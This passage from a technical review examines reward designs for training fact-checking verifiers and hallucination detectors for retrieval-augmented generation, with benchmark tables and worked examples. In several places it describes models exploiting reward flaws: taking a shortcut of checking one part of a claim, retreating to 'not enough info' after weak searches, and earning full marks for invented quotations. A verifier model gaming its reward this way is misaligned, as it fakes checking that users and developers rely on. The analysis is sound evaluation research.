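$R_{\text{label}}$ is 2 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required format. The fraction measures the overlap between the passages the verifier cites, $E_{\text{pred}}$, and those the annotators chose, $E_{\text{gold}}$. The weight $w$ reduces the reward for a right verdict when the verifier cites too little of the evidence. For "support" and "refute", $w$ is 1 if the verifier cites every passage in $E_{\text{gold}}$, 0.5 if it cites more than half of them, and 0 otherwise.

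Suppose a claim is true and has two gold passages. If a verifier answers "support" but cites only one of them, $w$ is 0 because the verifier has not found more than half the evidence, and the total reward is 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Citing both passages and nothing else would earn 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

For "not enough info", $w$ is always 1, because there is often nothing to cite. A verifier that has found half the gold evidence or less can therefore earn the label reward only with that verdict. This is mostly desirable in a RAG system, since a claim without evidence should fail. But the rule also makes it best for the verifier to give up after a poor search.

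He and colleagues trained on claims from two public collections, FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, starting with up to 3,000 per label from each. They gave GPT-4o each claim with enough evidence to judge it, and kept only the roughly 70% of claims for which it reproduced both the label and the gold evidence exactly. This removes faulty examples, such as a claim that Honda Racing is an annual event, paired with evidence about a motorcycle called the Honda Winner. It also removes claims that are hard for GPT-4o, so the verifier learns only from claims where GPT-4o's label matches the human one.

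The table shows results for two 3-billion-parameter models before and after training with GRPO. "Both" is the share of claims for which the verdict and the evidence are both right. The last three tests come from collections that He and colleagues did not train on.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B, verdict (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, both (%) | Llama 3.2 3B, verdict (%) | Llama 3.2 3B, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6 → 61.2 | 16.9 → 28.9 | 41.4 → 53.2 | 13.3 → 19.3 |
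| EX-FEVER | 42.7 → 61.1 | 17.6 → 31.7 | 37.3 → 59.3 | 17.2 → 28.5 |
| FEVER | 62.8 → 69.6 | 19.0 → 49.1 | 53.8 → 68.4 | 13.1 → 40.1 |
| SciFact | 54.4 → 63.4 | 22.8 → 38.8 | 47.5 → 66.5 | 14.4 → 31.7 |
| HoVer | 62.3 → 63.7 | 46.3 → 53.7 | 56.0 → 65.4 | 31.7 → 52.6 |

Every score rose, and practice at searching seems to have helped. Qwen scored 49.1% on FEVER for verdict and evidence together when it trained with searching, but 30.1% when it trained with the same reward and the evidence already in the prompt. Supervised training on reasoning written by GPT-4o left it at 19.9%, close to its score before training.

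The effect of training depended on the kind of claim. On FEVER, which consists mostly of short, single-sentence claims, Qwen's combined score for verdict and evidence rose from 5.0% to 45.7% on supported claims and from 1.7% to 46.7% on refuted ones. On SciFact, which uses claims from research papers, the trained model was right on 90.3% of the "not enough info" claims but on only 11.4% of the supported and 14.8% of the contradicted ones. More than half of its gain on SciFact came from "not enough info" claims, for which the test doesn't require all the gold evidence. Training therefore mainly made the model better at withholding judgement on unfamiliar scientific material.

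Without the weight $w$, the share of Qwen's answers that covered all the gold evidence fell sharply after 60 training steps. He et al. think the model had found a shortcut, such as checking one part of a claim and then accepting the whole.

### Four verdicts and a reward for each stage

With only three verdicts, no label fits a claim whose sources disagree. If the newspaper gave 21 May as the date the footbridge reopened and the council notice gave 14 May, there would be enough evidence, but it would conflict. AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims, has four labels: "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence". MARCH has no equivalent of the fourth label because its Checker must give a single number or "Cannot answer".

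Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, train a verifier called ProFact on AVeriTeC. It receives a claim and can search a store of web documents that the benchmark supplies. ProFact first writes up to five questions about the claim. It then searches for evidence and answers the questions one at a time, clearing the retrieved text from its context before each new question. Finally it gives a verdict based on the questions and answers. One model does all three stages, and each stage has its own reward:

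$$
R = \text{Match}(\hat{Q}, Q^*) + \text{Match}(\hat{H}, H^*) + \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y]
$$

$\hat{Q}$ is the set of questions the model writes and $\hat{H}$ the same questions with their answers, while $Q^*$ and $H^*$ are the annotators' versions. The last term is 1 if the verdict $\hat{y}$ equals the label $y$ and 0 otherwise. "Match" pairs the model's items with the annotators' so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then divides that total by the number of annotators' items. It measures similarity with METEOR, which counts shared words, including stems and synonyms.

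Because Match divides by the number of annotators' items, an extra question never lowers the reward, and only the limit of five discourages padding. METEOR also compares wording without testing whether an answer is true. If the annotators answered "How much did the repairs cost?" with "£2.4 million", the answer "£4.2 million" would earn nearly as much as theirs. Only the verdict reward can penalise that mistake, and only if the mistake leads to the wrong verdict.

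Yang and colleagues trained four Qwen models with GRPO on AVeriTeC's training claims, using groups of eight, and tested them on 500 others. They don't report how an untrained model performs in ProFact's workflow. The nearest comparison is InFact, a prompt-based workflow that uses the same four models. HerO fine-tunes a model for the verdict and has separate components for retrieval and questions. Each cell below gives verdict accuracy, then the AVeriTeC score, which counts a correct verdict only if its evidence is close enough to the annotators'.

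| Model | InFact | HerO | ProFact, verdict reward only | ProFact, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.8 / 8.5 | 61.0 / 43.4 | 64.6 / 34.4 | 68.8 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.7 / 23.7 | 67.8 / 42.8 | 62.8 / 31.0 | 70.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9 / 45.3 | 68.2 / 43.6 | 66.0 / 39.0 | 69.6 / 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 / 31.5 | 69.2 / 44.4 | 64.2 / 35.4 | 70.3 / 46.4 |

The smallest model, at 3B, gains 54 points over InFact, but this is weak evidence that it has learned to judge claims better. InFact's 14.8% is worse than picking one of the four labels at random, so the 3B model was probably failing to follow the workflow at all. The accuracy gain over HerO is 7.8 points for the 3B model and 1.1 points, or about five claims, for Qwen3-8B.

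Rewarding the intermediate stages raised accuracy by about 4 to 7 points over rewarding the verdict alone. The AVeriTeC score rose by 7 to 17 points, but part of that gain was to be expected because the benchmark's standard evidence scoring uses the same kind of word matching that the model had trained on.

Yang and colleagues do not report results for each label. If few claims are labelled "Conflicting Evidence", a verifier could be right on 70% of all claims and still hardly ever recognise a conflict.

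### A search for evidence against the claim

When sources conflict, a verifier that searches only for support may find just one side. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its search agent a separate action for seeking counter-evidence. The agent's other actions are to stop or to search the general web, Wikipedia, research papers, fact-checking sites, social media or Reddit.

ToE (Tree of Evidence) starts with the whole claim and splits it into smaller ones when the evidence is inconclusive. General language models write the search queries and classify each document as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. Reinforcement learning trains only a small network that chooses the next action based on 29 numbers, such as the type of claim and the amount of evidence found on each side. Judging by its layer sizes, this network has about 29,000 weights, compared with 3 billion in the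 smaller verifiers above.

After each search, a second network reads the evidence so far and produces two scores between 0 and 1. Veracity is the probability that the claim is true, and reliability is how strongly the evidence supports that judgement. The reward for search $t$ is roughly

$$
r_t = \Delta\text{rel}_t + 0.5\,|\Delta\text{ver}_t| + 0.05\min(n_t, 4) + b_t - 0.01
$$

where $n_t$ is the number of new pieces of evidence and $b_t$ a bonus of 0.1 for an authoritative source and 0.2 for high reliability. The formula in the paper has one more factor in the evidence term, which Wang and colleagues do not define.

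Suppose a search for evidence against the claim that the repairs cost £4.2 million finds the council notice. If reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and veracity falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.64. Evidence against a claim is therefore rewarded as much as evidence for it. But finding a misleading official page that moved veracity from 0.1 to 0.7 would also give a reward of 0.64, because the reward depends on how far the score moves, not whether it moves towards the truth.

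This reward uses no human labels. The network that scores the evidence was trained on an LLM judge's scores, so the search policy learns to maximise an approximation of those scores. Labels are probably used only to train a third network, which combines the scores from the tree and has a supervised target for the final result.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, ToE was right on 62% of claims from LIAR, 72% from PolitiFact, 60% from Check-COVID and 64% from a set of deliberately misleading claims. The same model answering without any search got 38%, 32%, 28% and 16%. Wang and colleagues do not compare the trained search policy with an untrained one, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The LIAR and PolitiFact claims both come from the PolitiFact website, which ToE can search, so its gains on those two sets may come simply from finding the published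 verdicts.

The effect of the counter-evidence action is just as uncertain. On 30 claims that Wang and colleagues collected by hand, removing this action cut accuracy from 80.0% to 63.3%, a difference of five claims. ToE identified six of the 12 false claims instead of nine, as we would expect if counter-evidence helps to expose them. But removing the social media searches also reduced the number of correct verdicts by five, and with only 30 claims, either drop could be due to chance.

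### When a whole group earns the same reward

Veri-R1 and ProFact reward evidence partly because a verdict alone provides little training signal. GRPO adds a more specific difficulty, which Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) discuss in *SEVA*. Their verifier takes a claim and a source document and returns a structured report containing matched phrases from the two texts, step-by-step reasoning about them, and a verdict with a confidence level. If the verifier rejects the claim, the report also includes the type of error and a suggested correction.

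Yuan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,992 reports written by GPT-4o-mini. They then applied GRPO with groups of eight, using 4,500 prompts from ANLI, a collection of difficult inference problems. With a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, the model did not improve over 350 training steps.

If all eight reports on a claim have the wrong verdict, the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation are all 0. The usual formula adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

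$$
A_i = \frac{0 - 0}{0 + \epsilon} = 0 \quad \text{for all eight reports}
$$

This is the blind spot of GRPO mentioned earlier, and it also covers a group in which all eight verdicts are right.

If each report succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance that all eight in a group succeed or all eight fail is $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. At $q = 0.05$ this is about 66%, so most of the computation on very hard claims is wasted. At $q = 0.37$, the rate Yuan and colleagues give for the start of training, it is about 2.5%. Claims vary in difficulty, so the real share of such groups would be higher.

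Groups with a mixture of rewards do not have this problem, as the table shows.

| Rewards in a group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 for every report |
| One 1, seven 0s | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 for the success, −0.38 for the rest |
| Two 1s, six 0s | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 for the successes, −0.58 for the rest |
| 1.13, 0.95, 0.71, 0.63, 0.42, 0.28, 0.15, 0 | 0.53 | 0.37 | From +1.62 down to −1.45 |

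Yuan and colleagues argue that the advantages also shrink towards zero when most of the rewards are 0, but under their own formula, a success has a larger advantage the rarer successes are within its group, until there are none. They report advantages between −0.05 and +0.04 at the end of the failed run. A group of eight with mixed rewards can't produce values that small, since the smallest possible magnitude is 0.38. Groups with equal rewards may have become common as the model settled on one verdict for each claim, but their advantages would be exactly zero. Something else in the training code or in how the values were recorded must account for the nonzero values.

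Their remedy grades each part of the report:

$$
R = 0.10R_f + 0.30R_a + 0.30R_c + 0.15R_l + 0.15R_d + R_{\text{cal}}
$$

$R_f$ scores the format, $R_a$ the matched phrases, $R_c$ the chain of reasoning, $R_l$ the verdict and $R_d$ the diagnosis of the error. $R_{\text{cal}}$ adds 0.15 times the stated confidence if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence if it is wrong. The last row of the table uses Yuan and colleagues' eight example rewards. These rewards all differ, so every report gets a different advantage. Even if all eight verdicts are wrong, the better-constructed reports now get higher rewards.

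A better-constructed report is not necessarily more accurate, however, because the reward does not check that quoted phrases appear in the source. A matched pair of phrases gets full marks if both are present and of reasonable length and the pair has a valid status such as "match". A report on the footbridge could attribute the invented quotation "repairs totalled £4.2 million" to the council notice and still get the maximum for $R_a$. The reasoning score similarly checks that each step has the required fields and a long enough explanation. According to Yuan and colleagues, a report with good reasoning and the wrong verdict scores about 0.63, while one with the right verdict and poor reasoning scores about 0.28.

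Training raised the share of correctly formatted reports from 72% to 100% and the average for matched phrases from 0.917 to 0.997, which shows that the model learnt to fill in the form. F1 on the 1,590 clearly labelled statements from Seo and colleagues rose from 64.9 to 69.0, which is the evidence that the model got better at checking. Yuan and colleagues give no score for the 3B model before it learnt to imitate the reports. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.2 without special training, and the 7B version of MiniCheck scored 81.2, so the model writes detailed reports but its verdicts are much weaker than those of the best simple classifiers.

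The graded reward also shifted SEVA's verdicts toward rejection. SEVA caught 74.6% of unsupported claims, up from 61.5%, but it wrongly rejected 35.9% of supported ones, up from 31.8%. The diagnosis score $R_d$ helps explain this, because a wrong rejection with an error type still earns 0.3, while a wrong acceptance earns 0. If a claim is equally likely to be supported or unsupported, rejecting it earns 0.65 on average and accepting it earns 0.5.

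### Marking the exact words

A verdict on a whole answer doesn't show which words are unsupported. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su et al., 2026) trains a system called RL4HS to reason about the documents and the answer, then mark the unsupported passages, or spans. The labels are the human annotations in RAGTruth.

The reward is the F1 between the two sets of marks. On RAGTruth this is usually a count of characters:

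$$
P = \frac{|\hat{S} \cap S^*|}{|\hat{S}|}, \qquad \text{Rec} = \frac{|\hat{S} \cap S^*|}{|S^*|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot P \cdot \text{Rec}}{P + \text{Rec}}
$$

$\hat{S}$ is the set of characters the model marks, and $S^*$ is the set the annotators marked. In the footbridge answer, annotators might mark "£4.2 million" (12 characters) and "the national government paid" (28 characters). A model that marks only the cost has a precision of 1, a recall of 12/40 and an F1 of 0.46. A model that marks only the payer has an F1 of 0.82. Unlike MARCH's questions, the reward covers claims without numbers, but it gives more weight to a long phrase than to a wrong digit.

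The reward also favours leaving text unmarked. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward in *SOPO*, giving 1 point when an answer contains no unsupported text and the model marks none. The model can easily earn the full reward on a faithful answer by marking nothing, but on an unfaithful one it must find the exact boundaries of each error. Su et al. developed Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), a modified version of GRPO, to correct this imbalance.

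Dong and colleagues compare a range of systems on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| o3, prompted | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
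| Qwen3-4B, then GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, then CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, then SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

RL4HS does well against much larger models, but LettuceDetect, a classifier trained without reinforcement learning, does slightly better. Dong and colleagues do not list RL4HS's untrained base model. Their own Qwen3-4B runs separate the stages of training, and most of the benefit seems to come from the labels. Supervised training raised F1 by about 15 points. Adding GRPO or CAPO raised it by less than 2 more points, and adding SOPO raised it by 4.6.

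SOPO gets its extra gain by handling all-zero groups differently. A larger model with fixed weights reads the verifier's faulty reasoning and replies with a guiding question, and the verifier tries again. Some attempts at a hard example then succeed, so the rewards within the group differ. Attempts that take more turns get a smaller reward, to keep the verifier from relying on help it won't have in use.

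Reinforcement learning made the verifier better at marking which words were unsupported, but made little difference to deciding whether an answer contained any unsupported text. On the second task, supervised training alone reached an F1 of 84.7 and SOPO reached 84.8, while GRPO and CAPO scored slightly lower. A system that only accepts or rejects whole answers would have gained almost nothing from the extra training.

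GPT-5's precision was low because more than two-thirds of the text it marked had not been marked by the annotators. Much of this was probably false alarms, but some may have been errors that the annotators missed, and GPT-5 may sometimes have marked a whole sentence where they had marked only a phrase. A model trained on RAGTruth learns the annotators' habits as well as how to find errors, and both raise its F1.

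### Labels or agreement

Most of the work of labelling is reading. For each of the 15,090 answers in RAGTruth's training set, a person had to compare the whole text with its sources. Training is a small burden by comparison, taking about 28 GPU-hours for SEVA's 3B model. MARCH avoids the annotation but needs at least three model calls for every training question, and more for the majority vote.

Most of the systems above replace part of the human work with a model. GPT-4o selected the claims used to train Veri-R1, GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports that SEVA was trained to imitate, and an LLM judge produced the scores used in ToE's search reward. This saves money, but the verifier can inherit the other model's mistakes, which brings back some of the risk that labels were meant to remove. Using a different model from the verifier makes it less likely that the verifier starts out with all the same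 mistakes.

Labels also limit a verifier to the kind of text that people have annotated. Veri-R1's weak results on supported and contradicted scientific claims are one sign of this. Yuan and colleagues found another when they trained a 7B version of SEVA further on examples aimed at its weak points. By the fourth round, its F1 had risen by 14.9 points on HaluEval but fallen by 12.4 on TruthfulQA. Even without such training, results on one task may not carry over to another. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a prompted GPT-5-mini had a span F1 of 0.60 on questions with supplied context but 0.44 on machine translation.

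A hospital could train MARCH on its own documents without annotating anything, but the check would cover only numbers. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* describes a method that also needs no labels and covers facts of any kind. The model splits its answer into atomic facts and judges them itself against outside sources. Unlike MARCH, this method does not protect the check by hiding the answer from the checker.

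The two rewards also treat the same mistakes differently.

| Case | Reward for matching a label | MARCH's reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the cost in the same way every time | Penalises the mistake | Gives the top reward |
| The answer invents who paid | Penalises accepting the claim | Ignores it, because there is no number |
| The annotator made a mistake | Penalises a correct verdict | Unaffected |
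| The verdict or figure is right but the evidence cited for it is wrong | Gives full marks, unless the evidence has its own reward | Gives the top reward |

Labels are the better choice where they exist, mainly because of the first two rows. But training on them improves the verifier, which doesn't by itself improve the answers users see. The simplest way to use the verifier to improve those answers is to generate several and let it choose. *RAGTruth* (2024) reports a test in which a detector trained on its labels compared answers from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Picking at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%, and picking the answer with fewer detected spans cut it to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no detected spans cut it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 questions without an answer.

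A verifier trained on labelled claims could also serve as the fixed judge in the writer's training, as Qwen3-32B did for Chen and colleagues. The writer would then learn from the labels indirectly. None of the papers on the verifiers described here reports trying this.

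## Penalising signs of hallucination inside the model

A fixed judge that reads every sampled answer against its documents makes training slow, especially if the judge is a large model. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a very small network whose input is measurements from inside the answering model rather than text. The network turns these measurements into a risk score, which lowers the reward.

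The system has three agents. A query planner splits the question into at most four simpler ones, an evidence selector picks documents from a fixed pool, and an answer generator writes the answer. None of the agents checks the result.

### Rewards for matching a reference answer

The three roles closely follow those of MMOA-RAG, which Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) built on Llama 3 8B and described in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. This is a different group from the one behind the binary reward. One shared model rewrites the question, chooses among ten retrieved documents and writes the answer, while the search engine stays fixed. PPO trains all three roles on the same reward, the word-level F1 score between the answer and a reference answer. An overlong answer or more than four sub-questions incurs a penalty of 0.5, and duplicate or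 badly formatted document numbers incur a penalty of 1.

After supervised training, this raised F1 from 44.7 to 48.3 on HotpotQA, from 43.0 to 46.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 46.7 to 48.6 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. Chen, Yan and colleagues measured only agreement with the reference answers, so the results don't show whether the documents supported the answers. In *Advancing Multi-Agent RAG Systems with Minimalist Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise train a planner and a worker using only the final answer. Their algorithm samples many attempts, keeps those with a high reward and trains the model to imitate them.

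Jia and colleagues argue that a reward like F1 barely penalises unsupported additions, but it does penalise those in their example. The question is when the Eiffel Tower was completed. One answer gives only the year, 1889, in a short sentence, and another adds the construction time and the number of iron parts and rivets, which the evidence does not mention. If the reference is "1889" and we ignore articles, as is usual, the short answer has one matching word out of six and an F1 of 0.29. The long answer has one out of 25 and an F1 of 0.08.

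F1 is much worse at detecting a small error in familiar wording. Suppose the reference answer to the footbridge question is "14 May 2022, at a cost of £2.4 million".

| Answer | Matching words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2022, at a cost of £4.2 million | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| The bridge reopened on 14 May 2022 and repairs cost £2.4 million | 6 of 11 | 0.63 |

The answer with the wrong cost gets the higher reward because its phrasing is closer to the reference. A second reward that penalised unsupported claims would help if its weight were large enough to reverse the ranking.

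### From attention heads to a risk score

Jia and colleagues call their scoring network a critic, but it differs from PPO's critic, which predicts the reward. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and at every token each head combines information from that token and earlier ones into a vector, or list of numbers. The scoring network uses only the length of each vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

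For head $h$ in layer $l$, with output $\mathbf{c}_t^{l,h}$ at token $t$ of an answer $a$ that has $T$ tokens, the average length is

$$
\bar{x}^{l,h}(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|\mathbf{c}_t^{l,h}\big\|_2
$$

If a head's output has lengths of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 over a three-token answer, the average is 1.2. The main text describes this average as the only measurement for each head, but the appendix adds the maximum, minimum and standard deviation.

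Most heads are little help in telling true answers from false ones, so Jia and colleagues pick out the useful heads with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw common misconceptions from people and from models trained on their writing. They take a true and a false answer to each question and compare each head's average for the two. If a head's average is higher for the true answer in 70 of 100 pairs, its accuracy is 70%. A head whose average is lower for the true answer in 70 pairs is just as useful, with the direction reversed. They keep roughly the most accurate tenth of the heads in a range of middle layers. They then train a small neural network on the same kind of pairs to turn the measurements into a risk $H$ between 0 and 1, and freeze the network.

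The idea comes from *NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which used the lengths for an easier task, answering multiple-choice questions. Each selected head votes for the option with the largest or smallest length at the last token. *NoVo* reached 78.09% on TruthfulQA with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The task is easier because it only requires ranking answers to the same question, not judging whether a single answer is false. A reward needs a score for each answer, and averaging over tokens makes small errors harder to detect, since two wrong tokens in a 50-token answer account for only 4% of the average.

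### One reward for three agents

After the generator has answered, every agent receives

$$
R = \alpha\, F_1(a, a^*) - \lambda H
$$

where $a^*$ is the reference answer, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.08. The critic can therefore lower the reward by at most 0.08. In the footbridge example, the answer with the wrong cost would keep at least 0.79 even at the maximum risk, still well above 0.63 for the correct answer. The critic mainly decides between answers that overlap with the reference about equally.

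*Features as Rewards* (2026) gives an internal signal more influence. It rewards a model for correcting or retracting its hallucinations. The reward multiplies the score from a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal features) by scores for legibility and relevance, so a low probe score lowers the whole reward even when the text is legible and relevant.

Jia and colleagues subtract a running average $b$ of recent rewards from $R$ to get the advantage used in the update. If $R$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.5, the advantage is 0.3 for all three agents, before any rescaling within the batch. The planner's sub-questions, the selector's choice of documents and the generator's answer then all become more likely, even if the plan was poor. Because $b$ averages rewards across different questions, the advantage also tends to be positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones.

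Each agent has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen main model, and PPO updates only that adapter. PPO compares the average log-probability per token of the agent's output before and after an update, and limits the change to about 20%. A further penalty discourages large steps away from the version that produced the sample, rather than from the agent's starting point as MARCH's drift penalty does.

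Jia and colleagues argue that freezing the main model keeps the critic's measurements stable. That holds only if they switch off the adapters while measuring, because the adapters alter the attention layers that produce the measurements. They do not say whether they switch them off. If the adapters stay on, the critic scores a model that differs more and more from the one it learnt from.

### The drop in unsupported answers

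The table shows the percentage of answers with unsupported claims on RAGTruth's question-answering task.

| Main model | Plain RAG | Self-RAG | MMOA-RAG | Jia and colleagues | Reduction from MMOA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.29 | 34.42 | 31.98 | 21.24 | 10.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.36 | 37.29 | 30.27 | 24.65 | 5.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.27 | 36.15 | 31.03 | 27.69 | 3.34 |

The reduction on Qwen3-8B is large, but the number of test answers is not reported. If there were 150, the reduction on Llama 2 13B would be only five answers.

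According to the appendix, these percentages come from GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, which counted an answer as unsupported if the evidence did not support every key claim. Qwen2.5-7B then judged the new system's answers again for two of the main models. It gave 21.11% for Qwen3-8B, almost the same as before, but 24.12% for Llama 2 13B instead of 27.69%. On Llama 2 13B, changing the judge moved the percentage slightly more than switching from MMOA-RAG to the new system did. Jia and colleagues did not have the second judge score MMOA-RAG, so we don't know whether the gap between the two systems would remain under that judge.

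Removing the critic from the Qwen3-8B system lowered average F1 over three datasets from 48.99 to 46.40, and exact matches with the reference from 41.35% to 38.69%. Freezing the generator during reinforcement learning lowered F1 more, to 44.80. But Jia and colleagues do not report the rate of unsupported answers without the critic, which is needed to show that the critic reduces hallucination. MMOA-RAG is not a substitute for the system without the critic. It also trains on F1 without a risk score, but its average F1 was higher, at 47.70, so other differences between the systems must also affect performance.

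A further experiment mixed up the risk scores within each batch, so that answers received one another's penalties. These are the results on RAGTruth:

| Risk score used in training | Recall | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.82 | 35.96 | 44.42 |
| Shuffled, $\lambda = 0.08$ | 38.20 | 37.50 | 46.21 |
| Real, $\lambda = 0.04$ | 47.98 | 35.03 | 46.96 |
| Real, $\lambda = 0.08$ | 48.08 | 38.18 | 47.89 |

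Recall was almost 10 points higher with the real critic's scores than with shuffled scores, which is strong evidence for the critic. The F1 evidence is weaker, because shuffled scores contain no information about the answer they penalise, yet they produced about half the F1 gain of the real scores. Either random penalties somehow help training, or F1 can vary by nearly two points between runs. The real critic's F1 lead over the shuffled scores is only 1.68 points, so variation of that size could account for it. The experiment also reports no rate of unsupported answers.

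### Unexplained baseline scores

For Self-RAG with Qwen3-8B, the paper gives 34.42 as both the recall on RAGTruth and the percentage of unsupported answers. A copying error seems more likely than two different measures agreeing to two decimal places by chance.

A wider pattern is harder to explain. Chen, Yan and colleagues tested five similar baselines with Llama 3 8B, partly on different datasets. If we compare their scores column by column with those for Qwen3-8B, 40 of the 45 pairs differ by a whole number of points or not at all. If the experiments were separate, we would expect this in about one pair in a hundred. All nine pairs for RAG-DDR, another method that trains the retrieval and answering stages together, fit the pattern. Each cell below gives accuracy (recall for RAGTruth), exact match and F1.

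| Source of the RAG-DDR scores | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yan and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA: 35.20 / 32.65 / 44.26 | 2WikiMultiHopQA: 40.49 / 39.45 / 44.18 | AmbigQA: 36.25 / 32.55 / 45.83 |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | RAGTruth: 47.20 / 36.65 / 46.26 | HotpotQA: 46.49 / 38.45 / 47.18 | 2WikiMultiHopQA: 47.25 / 42.55 / 49.83 |
| Difference | 12.00 / 4.00 / 2.00 | 6.00 / −1.00 / 3.00 | 11.00 / 10.00 / 4.00 |

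Jia and colleagues do not explain this pattern, and the scores alone don't show its cause. MMOA-RAG's scores do not follow the pattern, so it doesn't directly undermine the main comparison. But the other baseline scores for Qwen3-8B deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

### Truth and support

The critic learnt to recognise false answers, but the reward is meant to discourage unsupported ones. Even a perfect truth detector would accept the footbridge answer's unsupported claim about who paid if that claim happened to be true, and it would penalise an answer that accurately copied a misprinted cost from its source.

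The critic is far from perfect even at telling true answers from false ones. On TruthfulQA answers kept out of its training, it scored 75.92% on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen true one, so the critic puts about one pair in four in the wrong order, compared with one in two for guessing. The score is probably slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of several ways of selecting heads.

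The critic never compares a claim with a passage. The documents can still affect its score indirectly if they are in the prompt, because the attention heads draw on earlier text. To see if the measurements contain information about whether the documents support a claim, Jia and colleagues trained another critic on RAGTruth's human labels, and it reached 74.05%. The measurements evidently contain some of this information, but a critic trained on TruthfulQA may not have learnt to use it. Jia and colleagues did not test the critic used in the reward against RAGTruth's labels, though the labels were available.

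Other research gives reason to doubt that it would do well. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that read a model's internal states. With Llama 2 7B, labelling every business overview in RAGTruth as hallucinated and everything else as faithful gave an AUROC of 71%, close to the published detectors' scores. On question answering alone, the detectors scored between 57% and 71%. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, they scored between 48% and 55%, close to guessing. None of these detectors used exactly the same measurements as the critic, but moving from TruthfulQA to RAG is a similar change of task.

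The evidence is mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple true and false statements and found that they also worked on question answering, including questions that supply the relevant information. Probes trained on positive statements failed on negative ones in all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded in all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 50% as success in that test, which is a low standard for a training reward.

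An example from Jia and colleagues shows how the two goals can conflict. The question is why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died, and none of the selected passages gives a cause. The generator answers "not mentioned", which is faithful to those passages. MARCH's Checker would be right to reply "Cannot answer" here. But the reference answer is "stroke", so F1 is 0, and the critic rates the reply as high-risk, which lowers the reward further. Jia and colleagues say the critic correctly identified a problem. If the selector overlooked a useful passage, the penalty could train it to choose better, but it also trains the generator not to say that the information is missing.

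## LLM judges compared with trained checkers

A checker can be useful even if no model is trained on its verdicts. A company could run one on every answer before a user sees it. Its usefulness then depends on how well it detects unsupported claims, which can be measured against human labels by its precision (the share of its flags that mark real errors) and its recall (the share of real errors that it flags).

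Li and colleagues report neither figure for MARCH's Checker in the main text or appendix. One of their training plots shows "accuracy", but training used no human labels, so the curve presumably shows how often the two roles agreed. They conclude from the RAGTruth and FaithBench results that MARCH turns a small model into a "highly competitive factuality judge", but those tests scored the model's own answers, not its ability to catch other models' mistakes.

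Li and colleagues could easily run the missing test on RAGTruth, whose 2,700 test answers already have errors marked by humans. They could apply the Proposer and Checker to those answers and count how many marked errors led to a mismatch. Recall over all errors would probably be low because the questions cover only numbers. Recall on wrong numbers would measure how well the blinded check does the task it was built for.

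The nearest substitute is ContextualJudgeBench, where the MARCH model acts as an ordinary LLM judge. The model reads both answers it compares, so the benchmark measures how training changed its judgement, not how well the blinded check works.

### Choosing the better of two answers

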